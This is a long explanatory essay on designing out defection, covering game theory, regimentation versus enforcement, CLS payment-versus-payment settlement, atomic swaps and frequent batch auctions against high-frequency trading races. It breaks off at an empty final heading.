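# Making Defection Impossible by Design: Mechanisms, Smart Contracts, Commitment Devices and Verifiable Computation

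## What it means to make defection impossible

In game theory, a party defects when it takes a private gain by breaking or undercutting an arrangement that would leave everyone better off if everyone kept it. A government that builds missiles in breach of an arms treaty defects, and so does a buyer who takes delivery and never pays. Most remedies try to influence the potential defector through upbringing, reputation, contracts and courts. In a smaller group of remedies, a designer changes the situation so that a breach cannot take effect. Banks use such a design when they exchange currencies, programmers have built others on blockchains, and researchers now propose similar mechanisms for AI agents, AI chips and agreements between states competing over AI.

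The approach is most appealing when the parties do not trust each other and no court has authority over them, as is usual in an arms race. But somebody has to build and run the mechanism, and whoever does so may gain a great deal of power over everyone who relies on it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study defection mostly through one small game, the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American military think tank, tried it on two colleagues in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners, held separately, who must each decide whether to inform on the other. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the payoffs in dollars. The two players, Row and Column, each choose without knowing what the other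 will do. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row does better by defecting in both cases. Column faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

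For this argument to hold, each player needs to know only its own payoffs, and neither has to be spiteful or mistaken about the other. Talking beforehand does not help, because a non-binding promise to cooperate does not change the payoffs. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of moves from which no player can gain by changing its own move alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain 2 by defecting while the other cooperates.

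### Arms races

In an arms race, each side keeps investing to stay ahead, so all of them spend more or run more risk and none gains a lasting lead. Axelrod treats arms races as prisoner's dilemmas that the same players face repeatedly. Repetition changes the analysis because a player can respond to a defection. He invited game theorists to submit programs to a tournament of repeated games. The winner, Tit for Tat, was the simplest entry. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won again in a second, larger tournament whose entrants all knew the first result.

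Reciprocity of this sort needs no trust or central authority, but future rounds must matter enough to both sides. The payoffs above give a rough idea of how much. Suppose that another round follows each round with probability *d*, and that each player answers any defection by defecting for ever. Steady cooperation is then worth an average total of 3/(1 − *d*). A defector gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good as defection when *d* is at least one half.

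Slow detection makes the condition much harder to meet. If a breach goes unnoticed for *k* rounds, the cheater collects 5 in each of them, and cooperating is the better choice only if *d* to the power *k* is at least one half. With *d* at 0.9, cooperating is still better with a delay of six rounds, but not seven. This arithmetic underlies Axelrod's warning that arms control agreements can be stable only if each side can detect violations soon enough.

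Rising stakes weaken reciprocity further by increasing the gain from a single breach. They may also remove the fear of retaliation, because a side that expects one hidden push to give it a decisive lead has no later rounds to fear. Axelrod notes that cooperation unravels when the players know which round is the last, since nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, and so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the one before it. Reciprocity thus looks weakest in the most dangerous races, which is the main argument for something more reliable.

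However, the model applies only to races in which both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming. A government that expects to win outright and would rather race than stop does not face this dilemma, so it has no reason to join a mechanism that would end the competition.

### Three remedies

One remedy is to change what the players want. EconPort's *Commitment Problems and Devices*, a teaching module from the Experimental Economics Center, describes a hypothetical society in which people gain from dishonesty and are never caught. Once everyone believes that an all-seeing being sends the honest to Heaven and the dishonest to Hell, self-interested people choose honesty. Guilt can have a similar effect. If remorse lowers each player's payoff from defecting by 3, the defector's payoffs fall from 5 and 1 to 2 and −2, and cooperation becomes the better move whatever the other side does. But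 outsiders can't easily see remorse, so it gives little reassurance to a rival who cannot tell whether the other side has a conscience.

Deterrence leaves defection possible but penalises it. EconPort's example is omertà, the Mafia's code of silence, under which a member who gives evidence can expect a painful death. Suppose instead that a court imposes a fine *F* on a defector with probability *p*, so that the expected fine is *pF*. Against a cooperating partner, defecting then brings 5 − *pF* and cooperating brings 3, so the fine deters only if *pF* exceeds 2, the largest gain from defecting. A fine of 10 imposed on one breach in four averages 2.5, which is enough to deter a player who goes by expected payoffs. If the expected fine is between 1 and 2, a player still does better by defecting against a cooperator but now does better by cooperating against a defector, so one player defects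 and the other puts up with it.

Multiplying every payoff in the table by ten leaves the structure of the game unchanged but raises the gain from defecting against a cooperator to 20. The fine of 10 then fails to deter defection even if the court catches every breach. If the court catches only one breach in four, the fine would have to exceed 80. Fines that large can be more than defectors are able to pay or, when the defector is a powerful state, more than anyone is able to impose.

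The remaining remedy is to remove the option to defect. Its great attraction is that the size of the gain from defecting doesn't matter. If neither player can defect, mutual cooperation is the only possible outcome, whether defecting would have paid 5 or 5,000. But this holds only while the mechanism works. A player may be able to defeat it by attacking it, bribing the people who run it, doing business outside it or getting its rules changed. The cost of the cheapest of these is *K*, the cost of breaking. A player who pays *K* can defect again, and will if the gain is larger than *K*, so "impossible" usually means "too costly to break".

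The conditions *K* > 2 and *pF* > 2 are similar, so removal can be seen as a form of deterrence, but the breaker incurs *K* before gaining anything, and even if the attempt fails. Nobody has to detect the breach, prove who did it and then be willing to punish them, which is where threats between states tend to look doubtful. However, a newly discovered flaw can lower *K* overnight, and the same flaw may be exploited many times. The more people entrust to a mechanism, the more there is to gain by breaking it, so a design that was safe when it guarded little may be unsafe once it guards a lot.

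### Regimentation and enforcement

Computer scientists call removal "regimentation", where a system makes violation impossible, and deterrence "enforcement", where violation remains possible but participants have reasons to comply. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, trace the distinction in their field to a 1993 paper by Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot that compared law with computer systems. *Regulated MAS* uses "regulation" for what most others call enforcement. The distinction became a practical matter with electronic institutions, software environments where programs from different owners trade or negotiate under machine-readable rules. The designers had to decide, for each rule, whether to block a forbidden action or to allow it and punish it. AMELI, an early platform for such institutions, let programs execute only the actions that the rules allowed.

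In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre formalize the difference between regimentation and enforcement. They represent the situation as a tree in which each branch is a possible action. Regimentation removes the branches that lead to a violation. Enforcement keeps every branch but changes the payoffs at the ends so that violation becomes irrational, though a player who is irrational or miscalculates can still commit it.

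Automatic punishment is easy to confuse with prevention, because a machine can do either. Leonid Hurwicz's *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007) gives two examples of rules enforced by physical means without police. Some car parks have spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, and some tribes in what is now Washington state used to leave wrongdoers without a boat on an island too far out to swim ashore. The spikes are an automatic penalty, since a driver can still use the wrong exit and accept the damage. The island removes the option of leaving, at least until someone arrives with a boat.

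Regimentation can only prevent actions within what the system itself controls. Noriega and colleagues illustrate this with a bank. Its software can ensure that an account is never overdrawn, because the balance is an entry in the bank's own records. But it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds, because that happens outside the system. Similarly, a marketplace can control its own listings and payments, but not whether the seller ships the goods. A designer who wants to remove a move must therefore first bring it under the designer's control, and many of the moves that matter in an arms race take place in the rival's buildings.

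Blocking forbidden actions is not always desirable, even where it is possible. Grossi and colleagues note the common view that regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient. Rule-makers also make mistakes, and if no one can break a rule, no one can ignore it when it turns out to be wrong. Grossi and colleagues also formalise a compromise, in which the system lets an action go ahead and undoes it if the result is forbidden. If the rule forbids throwing a six, strict regimentation would have to ban the dice, whereas a rollback lets people throw and cancels the sixes. This works only when the result can be undone, which is true of a database entry but not of a missile launch.

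A recent experiment tested whether removal depends on the players' character. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) built a simulated mining settlement in which a central ledger checks every attempted act against the state of the world and rejects those that the rules do not allow. They then disabled parts of the inhabitants' minds, reset them in the middle of tasks, replaced them with a language model and fed them false testimony. Behaviour changed drastically. Inhabitants who believed the false testimony made 5,455 futile attempts to act on it, and the ledger rejected every one. The ledger did not accept a false claim that a duty was complete in any run. This is decent evidence that such a boundary can hold regardless of the kind of mind it constrains. It is not evidence of how hard the boundary is to break, since Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden note that they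 did not test a capable agent looking for a way round it.

### Binding oneself and others

Players can also use a commitment device, which removes or penalises some of their own future options so that others can rely on what they will do. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling made famous the paradox that a party can gain strength in bargaining by losing the freedom to back down. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) separates "soft" devices, which change a player's incentives, from "hard" ones, which remove options, as when an invader burns his own boats.

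A conditional commitment can solve the prisoner's dilemma, as Dafoe and colleagues explain. An unconditional one, like burning one's boats, does not, because if Row is bound to cooperate whatever happens, Column defects and gets 5. Suppose instead that Row binds itself to cooperate if and only if Column does. Column now gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. One player's commitment is enough, provided that Column believes it and that Row's device can respond to what Column actually does. Most of the engineering goes into meeting those two conditions.

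Smart contracts address the first of them. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger maintained by many computers, that holds assets and moves them automatically when its conditions are met. Two parties who have both deposited money in a smart contract don't have to trust each other to pay, but they do have to trust the code, and the contract can withhold only the assets deposited in it.

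Verifiable computation addresses the other proviso. It lets one party check what another computed without redoing all of it or seeing the private data. One example is attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about which software it is running. Checking alone doesn't remove the option to defect, but it raises *p* by making detection faster and more certain. The option is removed only when another mechanism withholds the benefit until the proof arrives.

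Mechanism design is the general theory of such arrangements. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes it as game theory "run in reverse". The designer starts from the desired result and looks for rules under which self-interested players, each with private information, will produce it. Hurwicz began this work in the 1960s and shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for it with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007).

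### Who guards the guardians

In his prize lecture, Hurwicz pointed out a weakness in the theory. The designer of a mechanism lists the legal moves and works out what players will do with them, but real players may have other moves. Hurwicz calls the game people actually play, which includes every feasible move, legal or illegal, the "true game". He therefore rejects the common claim that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself because no one gains by leaving it. No one gains by switching to another legal move, but someone may well gain by switching to an illegal one.

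His point applies fully to removing defection, because a designer who deletes it from the rules deletes it only from the legal game. In the true game, players may still be able to hack the server, bribe its administrator or strike the bargain somewhere else. The cost of breaking the design is the cost of the cheapest option that remains.

Rules that need enforcing need enforcers, who can break the rules too. Hurwicz takes his title from Juvenal, who asked who would guard the guards. Hurwicz thought it too gloomy to conclude that every guard needs another guard, without end. Some officials are honest and have the power to correct others, and voters can throw out a supervisor who tolerates corrupt subordinates. Ambitious officials can also help. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher officials with careers to advance arranged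 a sting. Three guards can also watch one another in a circle if the watching works, which presumably requires that they not collude. These answers are persuasive for a functioning democracy but apply poorly to rival states, which have no common electorate above them.

Grossi and colleagues meet the same regress in software and end it differently. An enforcer needs norms of its own, those norms need implementing in turn, and the sequence stops only at a level where every norm is regimented or automatically enforced. Even if the last enforcer is a machine, where Hurwicz had the voters, people build it, repair it and hold its passwords. Ghoroghi proposes a software verifier that would stop forbidden commands from reaching a building's equipment, but concedes that it will sometimes be wrong and calls it "an institution to be governed, not a bedrock to be assumed". Somebody must audit it and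 hear complaints when it blocks the wrong thing. So one has to ask which move a mechanism takes away, which moves it leaves in the true game, and who can change its rules.

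## Currency settlement: two payments that can only happen together

On 26 June 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, which was only the country's 35th largest bank but traded heavily in foreign currencies. It was 3.30 in the afternoon in Frankfurt, after the German banking day had ended and just as the American one was beginning. Several banks had already irrevocably paid Deutschmarks to Herstatt and were waiting to receive dollars in New York in exchange. The New York bank that handled Herstatt's dollar payments then suspended them all. Galati (2002), in *Settlement risk in foreign exchange markets and CLS Bank*, gives an estimate of $200 million for the transactions awaiting settlement. Bankers have since used the name "Herstatt risk" for the danger that one party to a currency trade pays and the other doesn't.

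Herstatt defaulted that afternoon because it could no longer pay anyone, not because it chose to cheat. But a bank that has paid first is left without the money it is owed in either case. Making each payment conditional on the other protects that bank whether its counterparty is dishonest or bankrupt.

The surviving New York banks made matters worse by holding back their own payments until they had received money. This was prudent for each bank, but if every bank waits for the others, none of them pays. Transfers through New York's clearing system fell by an estimated 60% over three days. Norman (2015), in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt*, reports that from 1 July the New York Clearing House allowed banks to recall a payment until the following morning. That helped the paying banks, but the recipients could no longer rely on the money, and British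 and Dutch bankers asked New York to reverse the change. Schroders, a London bank, told the Bank of England that raising six-month deposits now took half a day instead of five minutes.

The underlying problem was the delay between the two payments. Each currency normally settles in its home country, so a bank delivering yen in Tokyo could wait up to 12 hours for its dollars. Paperwork and cancellation deadlines made the real delay longer. Galati cites a 1995 central bank survey which found that more than three days could pass between a bank's last chance to cancel its payment and its confirmation that the other currency had arrived. A bank's exposure to a single trading partner could exceed its entire capital. Longer opening hours and better procedures shortened the delay during the 1990s, but whichever bank paid first was still exposed.

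### How CLS settles a trade

A group of large banks set up CLS (Continuous Linked Settlement) in 1997, and it began operating in September 2002. It uses payment-versus-payment, under which the final payment of one currency happens if and only if the final payment of the other does.

CLS makes the two payments together by recording both in one set of books. It holds an account at the central bank of every currency it settles, and each member bank holds an account at CLS with a sub-account for each currency. Suppose Bank A sells Bank B $100 million for €90 million. Both banks send instructions to CLS, which checks that they match and stores them until the settlement date. On that date, CLS debits A's dollars and credits them to B, and in the same step debits B's euros and credits them to A. If the trade fails CLS's risk tests, CLS makes none of these entries. Once made, the entries are final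 and irrevocable.

Galati describes the daily timetable at launch. Members submitted their trades by midnight, Central European Time. At 6.30 a.m. CLS told each member how much of each currency to pay in, and payments ran from 7.00 to noon with strict hourly deadlines. The schedule was built around the few hours when payment systems on different continents could be open together, which required Australia to hold a special evening session.

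The risk tests ensure that CLS does not lose money itself. A member may owe CLS one currency for part of the morning, but its total balance across all currencies must never fall below zero. CLS marks down the currencies a member holds and marks up those it owes, to allow for changes in exchange rates. It also limits how much a member can owe in any one currency and in total.

Netting makes the system affordable. Suppose A owes B $100 million, B owes C $95 million and C owes A $90 million, all from separate trades. Paying these debts one by one would take $285 million. But A owes only $10 million more than it is due, while B and C are each due $5 million more than they owe. So A pays $10 million into CLS, and CLS pays $5 million each to B and C. CLS still settles each trade in full on its books, and only the funding is net. According to CLS, netting cuts the cash that members need by more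 than 96% on average. In/out swaps bring it below 1% of the value of the trades. In such a swap, two members with opposite positions trade with each other to shrink what both must pay in, but one half of the swap settles outside CLS, which brings back a little of the risk that CLS exists to remove.

If a member fails to pay in, CLS does not promise to settle its remaining trades. The other banks keep the currency they were going to hand over, so they don't lose the full amount as Herstatt's partners did. But they may have to replace the trade at a worse price, or find at short notice the currency they had expected to receive. CLS has credit lines with private banks to help it pay out in the right currencies, but Galati notes that several defaults on one day could exhaust them. If exchange rates also moved far enough to wipe out the cushion, the surviving members would have to share the loss.

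Payment-versus-payment also removes the reason banks had in 1974 to wait for each other to pay first. A bank gains nothing by waiting if it knows its money can't leave without the other currency arriving. This applies only to payments inside the system. Norman points to delays outside it, in CHAPS, Britain's main system for large sterling payments, in the days before the government rescued two large banks in October 2008.

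### What remains outside

CLS now settles 18 currencies. It settled an average of $8.11 trillion a day in 2025, and a record $22.9 trillion on 17 December, according to its *Annual Report & Consolidated Accounts 31 December 2025*. The trade publication e-Forex reports that members needed $100 billion of funding on the record day, less than half a percent of the amount settled. These totals count both payments in every trade, and a currency swap involves two exchanges, so the value of the trades is much lower. CLS (2026) put that value at $2.83 trillion a day in June 2026, up 13.3% on a year earlier.

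The best evidence on what CLS and similar systems don't cover is *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (2026), an article from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. It reports how dealers in 49 jurisdictions settled their trades in April 2025. They settled more than $14 trillion on an average day, though this total is counted differently from CLS's own figures.

| Method of settlement | Share of daily value | Protection |
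|---|---|---|
| Payment-versus-payment | 36% | Removes settlement risk |
| Within one banking group | 35% | Lowers the risk |
| Netting before settlement | 15% | Shrinks the amount at risk |
| Accounts where the dealer controls the timing | 3% | Protects mainly the dealer |
| Separate payments in full | 10% | None |

The unprotected tenth came to more than $1.4 trillion a day. About a quarter of that was eligible for payment-versus-payment, but dealers settled it without that protection, in some cases because they had missed a deadline or could not meet the tight payment schedule. For the rest, the most common obstacle was that a trading partner lacked access to a suitable system. Other trades involved currencies that no such system covered, or had to settle on the same day, which current deadlines do not allow.

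CLS has done less to reduce settlement risk over the past two decades than its volumes suggest. Leaving out payments within banking groups, the unprotected share fell from 32% in 2006 to 15% in 2025, but the share settled by payment-versus-payment rose only from 54% to 56%. Most of the improvement came from netting, which reduces exposures without eliminating them and whose share nearly doubled. Payment-versus-payment, which does eliminate them, grew only slightly faster than the market. Part of the reason is that trading has shifted towards currencies that CLS does not settle, including the Chinese renminbi. CLS also acknowledges this shift in its *Statement on the BIS 2025 Triennial Survey's assessment of FX settlement risk* (2026). Adding a currency requires reliable payment systems, laws that make payments final and often looser capital controls, none of which CLS can supply.

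### Swapping without an operator

An atomic swap aims at the same result without an intermediary institution. It exchanges coins on one blockchain for coins on another through a pair of smart contracts called hashed timelock contracts. These rely on a hash function, which turns any data into a short string called a hash. Anyone with the data can compute its hash, but nobody can feasibly recover the data from the hash. Each contract holds coins and pays them to a named recipient who presents the data that produces a given hash before a deadline. After the deadline, the original owner can take the coins back.

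Suppose that Alice has $10,000 worth of bitcoin and wants Bob's ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, which is worth the same.

1. Alice picks a long random number, keeps it secret and computes its hash. She locks her bitcoin under the hash, for Bob to claim within 48 hours.
2. Bob checks her contract and copies the hash, which is public. He locks his ether under the same hash, for Alice to claim within 24 hours.
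3. Alice claims the ether by submitting her secret to Bob's contract, which makes the secret public.
4. Bob reads the secret and uses it to claim the bitcoin.

If Alice never claims, Bob gets his ether back after 24 hours and Alice gets her bitcoin back after 48. She cannot take the ether without giving Bob the key to the bitcoin. The deadlines must differ because if both contracts expired together, Alice could take the ether in the final minute and recover her bitcoin before Bob had time to respond. Her later refund date gives Bob at least a day to claim the bitcoin.

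Bob must still claim his coins before the deadline, though. If his computer is down, the Bitcoin network is too congested to process his claim, or someone pays the network's operators to ignore it, he can miss the deadline and Alice can end up with both sets of coins. Alice faces a similar risk if she claims too late, because her claim may reveal her secret but fail to go through in time. An atomic swap therefore guarantees "both or neither" only if the parties act on time and the blockchains are working.

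### The free option

Even when everything works, Alice has an advantage. Once Bob has locked his ether, he can't withdraw for 24 hours, while she can watch the market before deciding. Suppose bitcoin's price stays the same. If the ether rises to $11,000, she completes the swap and gains $1,000. If it falls to $9,000, she lets the swap lapse and keeps her bitcoin. Financiers call this right an option and normally charge for it, but Bob gives it to Alice for free.

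Alice's option is worth roughly 0.4 × *s* × *V* on average, where *V* is the value of the trade and *s* is the standard deviation of the change in the relative price of the two coins before the deadline. This assumes that changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, and that she keeps the gains and avoids the losses. If *s* is 4% for one day, the option is worth about $160, or 1.6% of the trade. That is a heavy cost for Bob, who would presumably ask for a better price or refuse to trade.

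A shorter deadline would reduce the option's value, since *s* grows roughly with the square root of time. A one-hour window would cut it to about $33 but make a missed deadline more likely. Bob could instead deter Alice from walking away by asking for a deposit that he keeps if she does. With a $500 deposit, she would do better to complete the trade unless the ether fell by more than 5%. Bob also has some leverage, because after Alice locks her bitcoin, he can delay locking his ether or never lock it, leaving her coins idle for two days.

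CLS leaves a similar gap, since trades can go unsettled if a bank doesn't pay in. But CLS's members are known, supervised institutions, and a bank that abandoned a losing trade would be breaking a legally confirmed contract. Alice may be anonymous, and her contract allows her to let the deadline pass. Both mechanisms prevent a party from taking the other side's money without paying, but they don't prevent a party from backing out. Law and reputation make backing out much harder for a bank than for Alice.

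### The price of an operator

The atomic swap also ties up far more money than CLS does. Alice and Bob must each lock the full value of the trade, for a day or more if the swap fails, while CLS's members fund less than 1% of the value of theirs. CLS can net trades because it sees everyone's trades and everyone pays through it, which means much of its efficiency comes from concentration. It can also handle ordinary dollars and euros, which a contract on a blockchain cannot seize or release.

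Concentrating so much settlement in CLS creates a risk of its own. If CLS stopped working for a day, banks used to funding only a hundredth of the value of their trades would have to find far more cash, accept the old risk of paying without being paid, or stop paying one another. Galati warned in 2002 that a technical fault at one member or in one national payment system could spread because payments run on a tight schedule. CLS now rehearses extreme scenarios with its members every year, and its chief risk officer considers AI-assisted cyberattacks a growing threat.

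Governments have responded by supervising CLS closely. In the United States, the Federal Reserve regulates it as a systemically important financial market utility. The British Treasury has recognised it as a payment system subject to direct supervision, and it must also meet European Union rules. The central banks whose currencies it settles oversee it jointly through a committee that the Federal Reserve organises. CLS belongs to 79 shareholders, nearly all of them members or their affiliates. At the end of 2025, 13 of its 21 directors represented shareholders. The chair must be an outsider.

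This is a credible way to oversee the bank that settles the trades, but it depends on central banks that already cooperate. A government that does not want trades in its currency to depend on an American-supervised bank has to stay out or use another system. Several exist, including one in Hong Kong that settles the offshore renminbi.

Central banks are also testing an arrangement between the two designs, in which an operator coordinates the payments without holding the money. Financial News' *Central banks see case for synchronised FX settlement but flag finality gaps* (2026) reports a trial by the Bank of England, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the Bank of Thailand. The operator asks each country's payment system to set funds aside, waits until all of them are ready and then instructs them to settle. This process worked across three quite different test systems, although the operator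 had to use an escrow account in Singapore's. The Bank of England plans a live service in 2028.

The central banks concede that this "does not eliminate risk from the end-to-end arrangement", because every system now depends on the coordinator. They also distinguish technical completion from legal finality. Once the first payment has gone through, cancelling the reservation of funds can no longer undo the trade, but each country's rules determine when a payment is legally final. In an insolvency, the law could therefore protect only one of the payments even though the software had completed both.

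## Stock exchanges: ending a race for speed by changing the auction

CLS protects banks by making two payments simultaneous, whereas most stock exchanges put one order ahead of another even when both arrive at practically the same moment. Trading firms therefore spend heavily to be first. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed ending this race by changing how exchanges match orders, without limiting what firms may spend.

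### How the order book rewards speed

Nearly all large exchanges run a continuous limit order book. Traders post offers to buy or sell at a stated price, and the exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Many of the offers come from market makers, firms that quote a price at which they will buy and a slightly higher one at which they will sell. They earn the difference, called the spread.

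Suppose a market maker is offering shares at £10.00 when public news raises their value to £10.05. It tries to cancel the offer, while other firms that have seen the news try to buy at the old price, a practice traders call sniping. If *N* equally fast firms, including the market maker, react at once, chance decides whose message the exchange handles first. The market maker is therefore sniped with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, or 80% of the time with five firms.

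A firm that is slightly faster than the others wins every time. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the resulting race as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two equally fast firms share £10 million a year from sniping, and a faster connection costs £2 million. If only one firm buys it, that firm takes the whole £10 million and keeps £8 million, while its rival gets nothing. If both buy it, they still split the £10 million, but each keeps £3 million instead of £5 million. Each firm earns more by buying the connection, whether or not its rival does, and they face the same choice again as soon as someone offers a faster one.

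Investors pay for all this through the spread. Suppose ten investors trade for each piece of news, the news moves the share's value by 5p, and the market maker quotes prices *h* pence either side of the true value. It collects 10*h* from the investors and loses 5 − *h* whenever it is sniped, so it expects 10*h* − (5 − *h*)(*N* − 1)/*N*. Each sniper expects (5 − *h*)/*N*. Firms can choose either role, so the two amounts must be equal, which gives 10*h* = 5 − *h* and an *h* of about 0.45p. In this model, *h* doesn't depend on the number of firms or their speed, so investors pay the same whether the races last a second or a microsecond, and faster technology doesn't reduce the profit from winning one.

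Budish, Cramton and Shim found this pattern in the prices of two nearly identical products, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, traded in Chicago, and a fund that tracks the same index, traded in New York. The two prices move together almost perfectly over several minutes, but in 2011 the correlation between their movements was only about 0.1 over ten milliseconds and 0.01 over one millisecond. When the prices briefly diverged, a fast trader could buy the cheaper product and sell the more expensive one. The median opportunity to do this lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit on each hardly changed. They estimated that this trade was worth about $75 million a year.

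### Clearing orders together

The proposed remedy, the frequent batch auction, divides the day into short intervals. During each interval, the exchange collects orders without showing or executing them. At the end, it adds up supply and demand and finds the single price at which they meet. All matched orders trade at that price, and the exchange ignores which came first.

Suppose a sniper reacts to news 0.1 milliseconds faster than the market maker. In a continuous market, the sniper wins every race. If the exchange instead holds an auction every 100 milliseconds, the market maker usually has time to withdraw its old offer before the next auction. The sniper's advantage matters only when the news breaks so late in the interval that the sniper can respond before the auction and the market maker can't. That window is 0.1 milliseconds long, so about one piece of news in a thousand falls within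 it.

Even then the sniper may gain nothing. If several firms are equally fast, they all bid for the shares offered at £10.00 and outbid one another until the price reaches £10.05, which is what the shares are worth. The market maker then loses nothing by its mistake. Firms can still buy faster cables, but the auction removes nearly all of the reward for doing so.

### What the race costs

Ordinary market data omit failed attempts, so researchers cannot use them to measure how common races are. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used a regulator's legal powers to obtain the missing messages. Their data cover every message for 350 large British stocks on the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in autumn 2015, including orders that arrived too late to trade and cancellations that arrived too late to withdraw a quote.

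The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day. The winner typically beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up 22% of trading volume in these stocks, although the average race was worth only about £2 and a fifth of them were unprofitable within a second. Six firms won 82% of the races. They made about 80% of the trades against stale quotes but had posted only 42% of those quotes, which means that much of the racing consisted of these six firms sniping everyone else.

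Aquilina and colleagues estimate that sniping adds about half a basis point (0.005%) to the cost of trading. The average spread was just over three basis points, so ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper for investors if the new design left the other costs of market making unchanged. Extrapolating from one exchange, they put the sums at stake in the world's stock markets at $5 billion a year.

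### Taiwan's switch

The best test of that assumption is Taiwan, which replaced batch auctions with continuous trading on 23 March 2020, amid the pandemic sell-off. It had been the only major market to run batch auctions all day, holding them every five seconds since 2014, according to BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*. The Taiwan Stock Exchange (2024) gives efficiency and transparency as its reasons for the change in *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market*.

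Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared 100 large Taiwanese stocks with similar Korean ones. Their main analysis left out February to April 2020 to limit the effect of the pandemic. After Taiwan switched to continuous trading, market makers' cost of trading with people who had reacted sooner or knew more rose by 36.4%. Their remaining costs and profits fell by 10.9%, perhaps because they could adjust their holdings at any moment instead of every five seconds. On balance, the spread investors actually paid rose by 5.1%. In the least traded third of the stocks, the two effects cancelled out.

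Sniping thus appears to be as costly as the theory predicts, but auctions also have costs, which the London estimate leaves out. Some of those costs may come from Taiwan's long interval between auctions, which is 50 times the one in the example above. In *Call auction frequency and market quality*, Twu and Wang (2018) found that the market improved as the exchange cut the interval from 25 seconds to 5.

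Citadel Securities, a large market maker with an obvious interest in the question, reached the opposite conclusion about the switch. Its 2022 paper, *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction*, compared Taiwan with Hong Kong and reported that volatility fell by 18% and that the number of shares on offer near the current price more than doubled. But volatility in Taiwan itself fell by only about 5.5%, and the rest of the 18% came from a rise in Hong Kong. Citadel had no direct measure of spreads under the auctions, so it used short-term volatility instead. Indriawan and colleagues, who used matched stocks and statistical controls, found that volatility rose by 5.4%.

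The increase in shares on offer is harder to dismiss, since Hong Kong saw no similar increase. However, Citadel had to compare the orders left over after each auction with those standing in a continuous book. The evidence on spreads favours the auctions. Eibelshäuser and Smetak (2022) report in *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* that Roberto Riccò and Kai Wang also found narrower spreads before the switch.

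Elsewhere, batch auctions exist only alongside continuous trading. Eibelshäuser and Smetak estimated that batch auctions made up around 1.5% of European trading in January 2019. In 2021 the exchange operator Cboe won permission to run them on one of its smaller American exchanges, where it planned to keep the continuous order book. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) noted that no major exchange had adopted them.

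Several exchanges have proposed a milder remedy, the speed bump, which delays messages by a fixed time. Delaying every message equally doesn't change who wins, because the messages stay in the same order. A bump protects market makers only if some messages skip it, for example if the exchange delays orders to buy or sell but not cancellations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rejected a Cboe plan of this kind in 2020 because Cboe had not shown that the unequal treatment was fair.

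### Objections to batching

Some objections concern the length of the interval. Traders who dislike uncertainty are worse off when they have to wait to learn whether they have traded. Eibelshäuser and Smetak cite two estimates of the best frequency that account for such losses, both roughly two auctions a second. That is less frequent than in the example but ten times as frequent as in Taiwan.

Very short intervals between auctions cause a different problem. In *Discrete or continuous trading?* (2016), Haas and Zoican argued that batching can widen spreads at many frequencies, because a market maker's quote still goes stale if the auction clears before the market maker has processed the news. In *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (2020), they and Mariana Khapko add that when auctions are very frequent, a fast trader is more likely to be the only one with the news, so nobody else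 bids the price up. They still conclude that batching reduces fast traders' profits compared with continuous trading.

Eibelshäuser and Smetak raise a more surprising objection of their own. They show that market makers can overcharge in a batch auction despite perfect competition when some traders have private information. Suppose a share is worth 100p, and each buy order signals that it is worth 1p more. One or two buy orders will arrive, with equal probability. A market maker with two shares could offer one at 101p and the other at 102p and break even in both cases. But if it raises the first price to 101.5p, it makes 0.5p when one order arrives and still breaks even when two do, because both shares then sell at 102p.

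A rival could undercut it by offering a share at 101.2p, but would lose 0.15p on average. If one order arrives, the rival makes 0.2p. If two arrive, the two cheapest offers are 101.2p and 101.5p, so the auction clears at 101.5p and the rival sells a share worth 102p at that price, losing 0.5p. The rival therefore stays away and the overcharging continues. Eibelshäuser and Smetak find that this can cost investors more than sniping does when trading is busy and private information is common relative to public news. They propose keeping the auctions but letting traders make their orders conditional on how far demand exceeds supply.

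### Why exchanges keep the race going

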